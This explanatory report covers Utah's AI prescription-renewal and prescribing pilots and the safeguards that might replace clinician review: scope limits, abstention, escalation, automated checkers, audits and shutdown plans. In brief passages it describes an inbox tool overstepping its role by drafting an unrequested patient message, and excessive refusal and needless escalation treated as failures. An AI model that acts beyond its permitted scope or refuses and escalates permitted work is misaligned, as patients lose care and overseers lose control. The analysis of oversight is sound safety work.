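Critics also objected that Doctronic doesn't have to obtain patients' full medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her kidney tests or blood pressure readings. If a hospital stopped her lisinopril last month, the old prescription might still look active.

In a memorandum of May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered three options. Under the first, Doctronic could renew a drug only after retrieving the patient's records or providing a free telehealth appointment. Under the second, it would recommend these steps and record why patients declined them. Under the third, it would carry on as before. The office chose the second, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a strict rule might exclude the people who would benefit most.

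The office also pointed out that ordinary renewals often happen without full records, which is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that doctors always study them. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug based on the pharmacy's own file. However, an emergency refill is meant to cover a gap until the patient reaches a prescriber, while Doctronic's software takes over the prescriber's decision. The memorandum also acknowledges that records matter most in long-term illness.

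The memorandum's case for the middle option has two weaknesses. It claims that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most, but the list includes metformin and statins, and the memorandum itself says that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins. It also relies on doctors reviewing every renewal in the first phase, but that protection will end just as missing information becomes more dangerous.

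The office did propose stricter rules for some drugs:

- **Flecainide**, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, would come off the list.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which reduce clotting, would require questions about bleeding before each renewal, up-to-date lab results, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a doctor's review twice a year after that.
- **Steroids** such as prednisone would require regular doctor's visits for long-term use, and the software could not renew short courses by itself.
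- **Chlorthalidone**, a blood pressure drug, would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days.

These proposals address several of the critics' concerns. They also suggest that the original drug list was too broad for the checks that came with it, even though clinical experts had removed some drugs before launch.

The memorandum also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for claims about renewals.

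### Psychiatric drugs, acne and the newer pilots

Utah's next agreement was with Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the 12-month agreement was signed in mid-March 2026. The software can renew only certain non-controlled drugs that a patient already takes, and it can't diagnose, change a dose or switch drugs. It must escalate if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

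Legion's review stages resemble Doctronic's but have pass marks, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. Doctors must agree with the software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. If every request counts, that allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail the first test, and so would the more lenient 97% figure. The two companies may count disagreements differently, but a published threshold makes it much harder to decide what counts as success after seeing the results.

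Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its software starts treatment. Bruce (2026) reported on October 5, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that Nolla could prescribe for acne. The software chooses from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

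Nolla therefore needs fewer approved cases than Doctronic before its software can act ahead of a doctor's review, although choosing a new treatment is harder than renewing an old one. A plausible justification is that Nolla's mistakes could do less harm. A patient who gets the wrong acne cream may have irritated skin and lose a few weeks of effective treatment, while a patient whose blood thinner is renewed when it should have been stopped could bleed to death. But doctors reviewing Nolla's first 100 cases will need to check whether the patient has acne at all, and diagnosis is rarely in question in a renewal.

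Utah's 2026 agreement with Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*) also avoids some earlier problems. Its 12 months begin at launch, so preparation doesn't use up any of that time. Nolla must send the state its terms of service before launch, and those terms can't disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

Nolla's was one of three pilots that Utah added that week. The other two cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The state announced outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026), and they could address one of the main gaps in the Doctronic results. Bruce also counted August AI among the companies with pilots on October 9.

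### Which pilots still had a doctor approving every case?

| Pilot | Doctors approve in advance | Latest public evidence of its stage |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Doctors reviewing all renewals, July 2026 |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Signed March 2026, no confirmed move to later review |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Approved October 2026, starting with advance approval |
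| August AI | Unconfirmed | Among the pilots by October 2026, stage unconfirmed |

August AI's position is the least clear. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the three October pilots could eventually provide care without human review. If August AI runs one of them, doctors probably checked its output at first, and it had only two months to move past that stage by early December.

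Doctors were still involved in the first phase of the trial, which Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle described to Fierce Healthcare as "still humans in the loop, doctors in the loop". News coverage has often described what the agreement may eventually allow as if it were already happening. In January, Nolan (2026) wrote in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* that an AI system was prescribing with "no doctor required". In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Utah was letting a chatbot renew prescriptions "without a doctor". Doctronic's own drug list also advertises the authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop".

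In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and it may have done so since. Even if it has, the signed agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. These reviews would happen after patients received their drugs, but the state would still get a doctor's verdict on each decision.

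## What safeguards can replace review of every case?

When doctors in Utah stop approving renewals in advance, other safeguards will have to replace their approval. Some limit what a tool is allowed to do, some stop doubtful outputs before they reach the patient, and others find mistakes afterwards. Several still need a clinician, though for fewer cases or at a more convenient time.

### Limits on what the tool can do

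A scope limit, such as Doctronic's drug list, restricts which patients, drugs or actions a tool may handle. A hard stop halts the tool whenever a particular condition occurs. For example, Legion has a rule that cases involving pregnancy always go to a clinician.

Such limits are more reliable when ordinary software enforces them than when they depend on an LLM following an instruction. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, recommends giving each tool access only to the records it needs. A tool that drafts insurance requests needs to read a patient's diagnoses but not to edit her list of medicines. Without permission to edit that list, it can't change a prescription even if it misinterprets its task. The guide contrasts this with an inbox tool that should only route messages, but infers that a test result needs follow-up and drafts an unrequested message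 to the patient.

Hard stops catch only the dangers that designers anticipated and that users report to the tool. The pregnancy rule can't protect a woman who doesn't yet know she is pregnant. Limits that are too strict also turn away patients the tool could have helped. Innolitics notes that the FDA's discussion paper treats excessive refusal as a failure, along with operating outside the tool's scope.

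### A fixed protocol behind the conversation

The chatbot in the earlier insulin example went from explaining insulin to recommending a dose. UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, avoids this by separating the conversation from the calculation. Innolitics infers in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* that the LLM turns the conversation into structured data and passes it to a fixed protocol. The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025 under record K253281 (FDA, 2025). According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc's maker describes it as the first cleared medical software with an LLM that talks to patients.

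The FDA's record describes how the app works:

1. A clinician prescribes the insulin and sets the starting dose, maximum dose, glucose target and rule for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by voice, chat or keypad. A connected glucose meter can also send readings.
3. The software applies the clinician's rule and tells the patient what dose to take until the next adjustment.
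4. If the patient reports a symptom covered by the protocol, the software may change the dose or lock. Any other symptom locks it, and it tells the patient to seek medical attention.

By default, the dose can change by no more than 20% at a time. It can increase every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and decrease daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

This design prevents the LLM from inventing a dose, but the LLM can still pass on a wrong number. Suppose a patient on 30 units says her glucose is 118, which is within her target range, and the app records 180. The app might then raise her dose to 36 units. If the same mistake led to three increases in a row, she would be on 52 units unless the clinician had set a lower maximum. A connected meter would avoid this problem. The symptom lock also depends on her mentioning that she feels shaky.

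UpDoc did no clinical testing for this clearance, which relied on software, security and usability tests and on the app's similarity to an older dose calculator. The clearance is therefore little evidence of how often real patients would end up on the wrong dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* also lets the company make some changes without a new submission, including changes to the highest dose clinicians can set and to the definition of low-glucose symptoms. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. But a new symptom definition could change which patients the app locks out, so clinics should check such updates before relying on them.

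### When the tool declines to decide

Many tools give each case a confidence score and abstain when the score is below a threshold. In the hypothetical example below, a tool would get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong if it decided them all. The last column assumes that clinicians get 5% of the cases escalated to them wrong.

| Confidence needed to decide | Cases decided by the tool | Tool's errors | Cases escalated | Errors by tool and clinicians |
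|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.70 | 900 | 25 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 700 | 10 | 300 | 25 |
| 0.98 | 400 | 4 | 600 | 34 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 prevents 15 of the tool's errors but adds 200 escalations, or about 13 per error prevented. Raising it again to 0.98 prevents only six more errors and adds 50 escalations for each. The strictest threshold is not the safest here, because it sends clinicians many cases that the tool would have got right, and clinicians make mistakes too. The best threshold therefore depends on how accurate the clinicians are, which can't be measured by testing the tool alone.

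A real system shows a similar trade-off. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes an AI agent that decided a case only when its diagnosis scored at least 0.90 for consistency. It decided 49.4% of cases, with 98.9% accuracy. In 1,000 cases, that would mean about five errors and 506 escalations. The choice of confidence signal can matter as much as the threshold. When the agent used the model's own stated probability instead, with a threshold of 0.98, it made about the same number of errors but decided only 22.5% of cases.

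The burden of escalating a case depends on what happens next. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* points out that abstaining adds almost no burden if a radiologist was going to read the scan anyway, but much more if the patient has to come back for another scan. The accuracy reported for a system that escalates cases also depends on how accurate the human is assumed to be. *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling* reports 100% accuracy for a system that sent 53.6% of cases to a counsellor, assuming the counsellor was always right. If the counsellor were right 90% of the time, accuracy would be about 95%.

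Abstention misses errors that the tool makes confidently. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, keeping only the most confident quarter of the digestive tract images raised accuracy from 68% to 85%. But sensitivity on those images was only 61%, so the tool missed about four in ten of the abnormal ones. Most of the improvement came from recognising normal images. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that his team saw LLMs give the same confidence score to a textbook case and to a patient unlike any the models had been validated on.

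LLMs also rarely abstain from answering. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, removed the right answer from medical exam questions and added "I abstain" as an option, but the models seldom chose it. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that larger models were not reliably better at abstaining. Offering an option to abstain generally raised the models' measured uncertainty more than deleting key facts from the question did. Clinicians would want missing facts to have the larger effect, because they are a better reason to abstain.

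Asking the patient another question may be better than abstaining, but models don't always ask at the right time. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three LLMs 50 synthetic cases at four stages of completeness. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician, and at least two of them disagreed in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases that were already complete. When it could only decide or abstain, Qwen made 32 wrong decisions and 105 correct ones. Adding the option to ask prevented 14 of the wrong decisions but also 43 of the correct ones.

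### When nobody answers an escalation

An escalation protects the patient only if somebody responds in time. In the earlier example of 1,000 renewal requests, the software escalated 140. If that many requests arrive every day and each escalation takes five minutes, doctors need almost 12 hours a day to handle the escalations. One doctor working an eight-hour shift would get through 96 a day, and 220 patients would be waiting by the end of a five-day week.

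Some services set a deadline for review or share the work among several people. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can also edit a reply or take over the conversation. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, sends questions it can't answer to a group of nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. A group is less likely than one person to be unavailable, but voting takes time.

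Designers also have to decide what the tool does once the deadline passes, based on how dangerous it is to wait. The tool should immediately tell someone with chest pain that they need an ambulance. It can tell a patient waiting for lisinopril about the delay and explain how to ask a pharmacist for an emergency refill. Blood thinners are harder because a gap in treatment can cause a stroke, while automatic renewal can cause a serious bleed if the drug is no longer suitable, so the tool needs to reach an on-call clinician.

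Sending every doubtful case to an emergency department would only move the staffing problem there. Innolitics reports that the FDA's paper describes both too little and too much escalation as harmful. Staff who receive many needless escalations may also develop alert fatigue.

### Automated checkers

Software can check every output, day or night. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested a checker with 15 fixed rules. The LLM had to submit a structured "safety card" with each answer, listing the type of action, its confidence and any missing information. The rules covered whether the card was complete, whether the answer exceeded the tool's authority, and whether the evidence supported it. The checker immediately blocked any answer with a wrong patient identifier. For most other violations, it returned the answer to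 the LLM for repair, up to twice, before escalating it.

The researchers ran five LLMs on 200 synthetic cases. With **handoff**, a message telling the patient to consult a clinician replaced any answer that the checker blocked or escalated. Without handoff, the researchers scored the LLM's own answer. The table shows how often answers broke the rules with the version of the checker that the researchers recommend.

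| LLM | Violations with no checker | With checker and handoff | With checker, no handoff | Answers approved by the checker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Llama 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.5% |

With handoff, all five LLMs look fairly safe, but Qwen achieves this by withholding almost half of its answers. Without handoff, safety depends on whether the LLM can repair its mistakes. Qwen often failed to produce a valid safety card, so the checker had nothing to repair. Some of its violations were therefore formatting failures rather than dangerous advice. The two best LLMs repaired most of their violations and hardly needed the handoff. Stronger LLMs available in late 2026 would probably need it even less.

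A low violation rate means only that the answers followed the rules. In a larger test, Llama 70B answered 2,935 questions based on records from three hospitals. When the checker was used, the violation rate was 0.0% with handoff and 2.4% without it. An emergency doctor then reviewed 50 of the outputs without knowing the checker's verdicts. Of the 30 that the checker had approved, the doctor judged five potentially harmful, including two potentially catastrophic ones. The problems were misread lab results, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug, none of which the rules were designed to catch.

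The five potentially harmful answers were 17% of the 30 approved (95% confidence interval 7% to 34%). One doctor's judgment of 30 answers is weak evidence, but even 7% would mean 70 potentially harmful answers in every 1,000 approved. The other 20 outputs were messages that had replaced intercepted answers. The doctor rated none of them harmful but found that all 20 lacked critical information, because they only told patients to consult a provider. Patients would still have to find one themselves, even at midnight.

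The obvious next step is to have a second model check the reasoning. Wu and colleagues tried a simple version, a statistical model trained to predict which answers were risky. Given one risky answer and one safe one, it would rank them correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using it alongside the rules brought no improvement.

A more capable LLM should do better, but it may share the first model's mistakes. Suppose the first makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases and the second normally catches 80% of errors. If that rate held for every kind of error, 40 would remain. But suppose half of the errors come from a weakness both models share, and the second catches only 20% of those. It would then miss 80 of the shared errors and 20 of the others, leaving 100.

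Models trained on similar material can have similar gaps. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, three models with different designs failed on the same outside cases, and tumour size affected the results more than model design did. The same missing fact, such as kidney disease that a patient never mentions, can also mislead two models.

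A checker is most useful when it has information or methods that the first model lacks, such as recent lab results or a separate dose calculator. It should also be able to abstain when it is unsure. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that LLMs grading clinical answers seldom abstained. When such a grader gives a wrong verdict instead of abstaining, the system gets no signal from it to refer the case to a doctor.

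### Holding back advice until a doctor approves

Google's g-AMIE, or "guardrailed" AMIE, interviews the patient without a doctor present but gives no individual diagnosis or treatment advice. A separate LLM component checks each reply for such advice and can rewrite the reply up to three times. When a simulated patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

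After the interview, a doctor reads g-AMIE's draft note and patient message alongside the full transcript, edits the drafts, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. A doctor therefore still reviews every case, but can do so whenever convenient instead of supervising the interview live.

The table gives further results from the 60-scenario comparison described earlier.

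| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI rater | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Consultation after review rated poor or worse | 20% | 35% | 25% |

g-AMIE also asked about 64% of the warning signs that examiners had listed, compared with 40% and 52% for the two human groups. But the comparison favours the AI, because doctors don't normally take a history by text while keeping their diagnosis to themselves, and they had no training in doing so.

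Reviewing a case took about 40% less time than doctors in an earlier study spent on a full consultation by text. At that rate, a doctor could handle about 1.7 times as many patients, which is useful but far less than removing review would allow. The reviewing doctors also found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

Doctors also missed problems during review. As described earlier, they made the AI's diagnoses worse more often than better, and independent raters judged that they failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. One of g-AMIE's notes overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The pain appeared only in the transcript, so a doctor who read only the note could easily have accepted that reasoning. Waiting for review is also a risk in an emergency, so a real service would need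 g-AMIE to tell some patients to seek help immediately.

### Auditing a sample

Once a tool acts alone, auditors can check some of its decisions later. Suppose they check a random share s of cases and recognise a share r of the errors they see. The chance of finding any particular error is s × r. The average number of errors that occur, up to and including the first one found, is:

1 / (s × r)

If auditors check 10% of cases and recognise every error in them, the first error they find will be, on average, the tenth to occur. At one error per 1,000 cases, that takes 10,000 cases, or more than three months for a service handling 100 cases a day. If auditors recognise only half of the errors in the cases they check, the averages double to 20 errors and 20,000 cases.

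These are averages, and an unlucky service could wait much longer. A 10% sample has a 35% chance of missing all of the first ten errors. The chance of finding at least one reaches 90% only after the service has made 22 errors. An audit that has found no errors after a few thousand cases is therefore weak evidence that the tool is safe.

Auditors can find errors sooner, without reviewing more cases, by checking high-risk cases more often. Suppose 2,000 of every 10,000 cases are high-risk, perhaps because the patient takes a blood thinner or has several illnesses, and these cases contain 60% of the errors. Auditors could check 40% of the high-risk cases and 2.5% of the rest. They would review 1,000 cases and see 25% of the errors, compared with 10% if they chose 1,000 cases at random.

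Pharmacists and patients can find errors that the sample misses. The table adds a pharmacist who notices 20% of errors and patients who report 10%, on the assumption that each finds errors independently of the others.

| Checks in place | Chance of finding each error | Errors up to the first one found | Cases at one error per 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random 10% sample | 10% | 10 | 10,000 |
| Risk-based sample of the same size | 25% | 4 | 4,000 |
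| Plus pharmacist | 40% | 2.5 | 2,500 |
| Plus patient reports | 46% | 2.2 | 2,200 |

A pharmacist can stop a bad prescription before the patient takes it, which a later audit can't do. But it is optimistic to assume that patients and pharmacists catch errors independently. Both tend to notice a wrong drug name or an obvious rash, while everyone may miss slow kidney damage. Someone also has to receive and compare their reports, or three pharmacists in different towns might each correct the same mistake without anyone realising that the software keeps making it.

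If designers have misjudged which cases are risky, auditors using risk-based sampling will be slow to find out. They see only one in 40 of the errors in the supposedly low-risk group, so on average 40 such errors occur by the time they find one. Keeping part of the sample random limits this problem.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats the delay between an action and its discovery as a central measure of safety. It accepts review after the fact only when staff can easily reverse the action, there are too many cases to review individually, and the service can detect unusual actions before they cause harm. It also recommends logging the tool's actions in as much detail as a clinician's. When an auditor finds a bad renewal, the log should let staff find other patients who received the same advice. Regulators may also want the monitoring results as evidence.

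### Who can switch the tool off?

Finding an error helps later patients only if someone acts on it. In Utah, the medical licensing board could only recommend suspending Doctronic's pilot. Before a service starts treating patients, it should settle who can order a suspension.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* says that a shutdown plan should specify what pauses the tool automatically, who may pause and restart it, how staff will work in the meantime, and how often they test the shutdown. It recommends that clinicians and the hospital's information specialists, not the vendor, choose the triggers. In one example, a tool that submits insurance requests stops if an insurer's approval rate moves far from normal.

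A renewal service could use a similar trigger. Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of requests during its first five months, or about 360 in every 500. Chance alone would rarely move that count by more than 30, so the service could pause whenever the software recommends renewal in fewer than 330 or more than 390 of the last 500 requests. If an update made it recommend renewal in half of the cases it used to escalate, the count would rise to about 430 and trigger the pause.

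That trigger would not detect an update that made the software approve more unsafe requests and reject an equal number of safe ones, because the total number of approvals would stay the same. Services also need triggers based on harm. If the software renews a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy for a woman who has said she is pregnant, a hard stop has failed, and that one case should be enough to pause its renewals of the drug. A few minor disagreements between doctors and the software could wait for the next audit.

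Shutting down the whole service disrupts care for patients who depend on it. It would often be enough to suspend one drug, return to an earlier version of the software or have doctors approve every case again. The last option works only if enough doctors are available at short notice, and a service that has replaced most of its reviewers may not have them.

A clinical AI tool should be easier to pause than to restart. A pharmacist or on-call doctor who sees a dangerous pattern at night should be able to stop it without waiting for a committee. Before it restarts, someone, preferably a person who doesn't profit from the service, should have to explain what went wrong and test the fix.

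The guide recommends practising a shutdown before the tool acts alone. A drill can show that the pause command doesn't reach every part of the system, or that the manual process depends on staff who don't work nights and weekends. At least one weekend drill would test the plan when the fewest people are available to take over.

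## What evidence is needed before clinician review is removed?

Before a service stops having clinicians approve each case, it needs to know how often its tool will harm patients without that review. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which clinicians were still checking the tool's outputs, so it measures the tool and the clinicians together.

Suppose a prescribing tool makes a serious error in 10 of every 1,000 cases, and its reviewers stop eight of them. A study of this service would find two harmful prescriptions per 1,000 cases, but the rate would rise to ten if the service dropped the reviewers. Another tool might make only two serious errors per 1,000 cases, with reviewers who catch neither. A study of that tool would find the same rate of harm, and the rate would stay the same without reviewers. In the earlier formula, a supervised study measures e(1 − c), but the service needs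 to know e, the tool's error rate before review.

Researchers can count a tool's errors directly if a pilot records what the tool decided before a reviewer changed it, as Doctronic's did. This count includes only the errors that reviewers recognised, and it doesn't show what those errors would have done if nobody had caught them. If a doctor blocks a renewal because a kidney test is missing, nobody learns whether the drug would have hurt the patient.

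Reviewers also affect the rest of the service. A pharmacist may ask fewer questions about a prescription that a doctor has approved. Escalated cases get quick answers while doctors are on duty to review every output, but will probably get slower ones once most of those doctors move to other work. A supervised study can also underestimate how well a tool would perform alone if reviewers introduce errors into many of its correct outputs, as they did with some of g-AMIE's diagnoses.

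The most direct test would be to randomly assign cases to clinician approval in advance or review afterwards, then compare patient outcomes. NICE has moved towards this by requesting data on DERM with and without a second read. Such a trial is easiest to justify when a doctor can reverse a bad decision within a day or so, but many of the decisions people worry about most can't be reversed that quickly.

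### When the doctor and the tool are both wrong

Suppose a 70-year-old man takes lisinopril and has recently swapped table salt for a low-sodium substitute made mostly of potassium chloride. Lisinopril makes the body retain potassium, and too much potassium can stop the heart. When he fills in the software's questionnaire, he reports no new medicines because he doesn't think of salt as one. The software recommends renewing the prescription, and a doctor who reads the same answers approves. The study counts this agreement between doctor and software as a success.

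The table shows how two tools with the same agreement rate can differ in safety. Each handles 1,000 hypothetical requests.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doctor and tool agree | 970 | 970 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 25 |
| Doctor and tool disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Tool wrong, doctor right | 10 | 10 |
| Tool's total errors | 12 | 35 |

Both tools have 97% agreement, but Tool B makes almost three times as many errors.

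Agreement can be used to estimate the effect of removing review. Errors shared by the doctor and the software would reach patients with or without this doctor, so removing the doctor adds 10 errors for either tool and avoids up to 20 wrongful overrides. But the doctor in such a study reads only the software's file. The man's own doctor might have ordered a blood test at his next visit and found the problem. High agreement can therefore show that a doctor who only reads the file adds little, even when patients are less safe than they would be in ordinary care.

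To find errors that the tool and the reviewer share, researchers need information that neither had, such as a blood test, the full medical record or later hospital admissions. They need it for a sample of the cases where the two agreed as well, because they will miss the shared errors if they investigate only the disagreements.

### What a run of clean cases proves

Serious harm is usually rare, so a small study may well record none. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate when a study finds no serious errors.

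| Cases with no serious error | Upper bound on the rate | Errors this would allow in 100,000 cases |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The sample sizes in the first two rows match those of the AMIE clinic study and the first phase of Doctronic's pilot. The true rate may be far below these bounds, or even zero, but 250 cases without serious harm aren't enough to distinguish a very safe tool from one that seriously harms one patient in 100.

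If a study finds one serious error in n cases, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n. A study with one error in 3,000 cases can therefore rule out only rates above 0.16%. To rule out rates above 0.1%, it would need about 4,700 cases in total, with no further errors.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only a share r of these errors, the bound becomes 3/(n × r). If they recognise half, finding no serious errors in 250 cases is still compatible with a serious error rate of 2.4%.

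A second assumption is that later patients will resemble the ones in the study. Suppose a tool seriously harms 1% of patients with kidney disease and 0.05% of other patients. In a study where 5% of patients have kidney disease, the overall rate is just under 0.1%. If the service later expands to clinics where 30% have it, the rate there is about 0.34%, even though the software is the same.

Changes to the software cause a similar problem. Strictly speaking, a new model starts again with no clean cases. A service that handles 100 cases a day and changes its model every three months would collect about 9,000 cases per version, enough for a bound of 0.03%. At ten cases a day, the bound would never fall below about 0.3%. The company may not choose when the model changes. Arnold & Porter point out that the supplier of the underlying LLM can update it, and the FDA is asking how device makers should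 detect such updates.

Each group of patients also needs its own count. If 5% of 3,000 patients have kidney disease, a record with no errors includes only 150 such patients, and the upper bound on the error rate for that group is 2%. If 1% are pregnant, the bound for those 30 patients is about 10%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 300,000 cases unless the service sought out pregnant patients. A service can recruit more patients from the groups of concern, or send everyone in those groups to a doctor.

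Some pooling of evidence across drugs is reasonable. Two statins are likely to cause problems for similar reasons, so experience with one is some evidence about the other. But thousands of safe renewals of an allergy tablet are almost no evidence about blood thinners.

### What the FDA would test first

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, which introduced the two-axis risk grid, also describes how makers might show that a generative AI device is competent. Nobody can test every question a patient might ask a chatbot. According to Innolitics, the FDA compares these devices to doctors, who qualify without facing every situation they will later meet.

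The first stage is **benchmarking**, which means running the device through standard tests without involving patients. The FDA lists ten elements in four groups:

| Group | Examples of what the tests would check |
|---|---|
| Safety | Whether the device escalates soon enough as a case gets worse, stays within its scope and admits uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Whether it knows current guidelines, asks useful follow-up questions, calculates doses correctly and communicates clearly |
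| Generalisability | Whether its answers hold up when users rephrase a question, and across dialects, literacy levels and patient groups |
| Agentic conduct | Whether it plans safely, notices when another piece of software fails and stops for a person before an irreversible action |

The last group applies only to devices that carry out tasks in several steps. It also assumes that a person is available when the device stops, so a service without reviewers would need to show who that person is.

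The tests apply to the finished device, because its instructions, data sources, guardrails and interface can all change how the underlying LLM behaves. *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical* (Giese, 2026) reports a study of therapy agents from the company Limbic that supports this choice. Four LLMs varied in quality when researchers tested them alone, but performed similarly inside Limbic's system of checks. This is also mild evidence that some earlier test results can still apply after a maker changes the LLM. However, the study compared average session quality, and a new LLM could match the old one on average and still have a new dangerous flaw.

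Benchmarking can cover far more cases than any clinical study. A developer could run 30,000 simulated conversations and, if none contained a serious error, get an upper bound of 0.01% on the rate of serious errors. But the bound would apply only to simulated patients, who may reveal more than real ones do. In the Oxford chatbot study, LLMs playing patients did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. If the test is public, an LLM may also have seen the questions in its training data. The FDA is considering whether independent organisations could keep test sets private.

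Some benchmark scores look acceptable only because a clinician is available to step in. Limbic's detector for messages that suggest suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse scored 0.69 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. If the two were equal, the detector would miss 31% of risky messages. In Limbic's telephone therapy service, Unpacked, clinicians review sessions and receive safety alerts, and the service excludes people with suicidal thoughts. A detector this weak would be alarming without those protections, and even with them, an alert that relies on the detector won't sound when the detector misses a risky message.

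### Five ways to confirm the results

Good benchmark results may not carry over to real clinics, so the FDA is also considering "clinical confirmation". Innolitics lists five forms of it, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure.

| Method | What researchers do | Main gap for a tool with no reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the device on old cases | Clinicians often collected the information, and the tool's decisions affected nobody |
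| Shadow deployment | Run it on live cases and hide its outputs | Nobody sees how patients respond to the outputs |
| Standardised patients | Have trained actors play set scenarios | Actors follow a script, and the scenarios don't show how common a problem is |
| Clinician adjudication | Have independent clinicians judge real cases | The judges may lack the same facts as the tool |
| Prospective study | Follow people who use the device | If reviewers stay in place, it measures them too |

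Shadow deployment is particularly useful for a tool that might later act alone. Doctors never see the tool's output, so automation bias can't make them agree with it. Following the patients afterwards is also one of the few safe ways to find errors that the doctor and the tool share. For example, if both approve a renewal and the patient is then admitted to hospital with dangerously high potassium, the case counts against both. Researchers learn less from cases where the tool would have approved a renewal that the doctor refused, because the patient never takes the drug and they have to guess what would have happened.

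Giese argues that neither retrospective tests nor shadow deployment work for conversational devices, because each reply affects what the patient says next. A chatbot hidden from the patient can't ask whether their chest pain spreads to the arm and hear the answer. Researchers could still show it a real conversation up to some point and check whether it would call for help, but this would test only that decision and leave out the questioning that led up to it.

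The FDA wants adjudicators to be independent of both the device's maker and the LLM's developer, and it would expect the same of an LLM acting as judge. Doctronic's results came from the company's own doctors, so they would not meet this standard.

Limbic's main study combined several of these methods. Its 227 participants had concerns such as low mood or worry but did not report being at risk of harming themselves. Researchers randomly assigned each participant to a session with a licensed human therapist, an LLM alone, or an LLM inside Limbic's system. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session. On a standard scale of therapist competence, Limbic's agents averaged 4.5 and the LLMs alone averaged 3.2. About three quarters of the AI-led sessions passed a mark that only the top tenth of human sessions reached.

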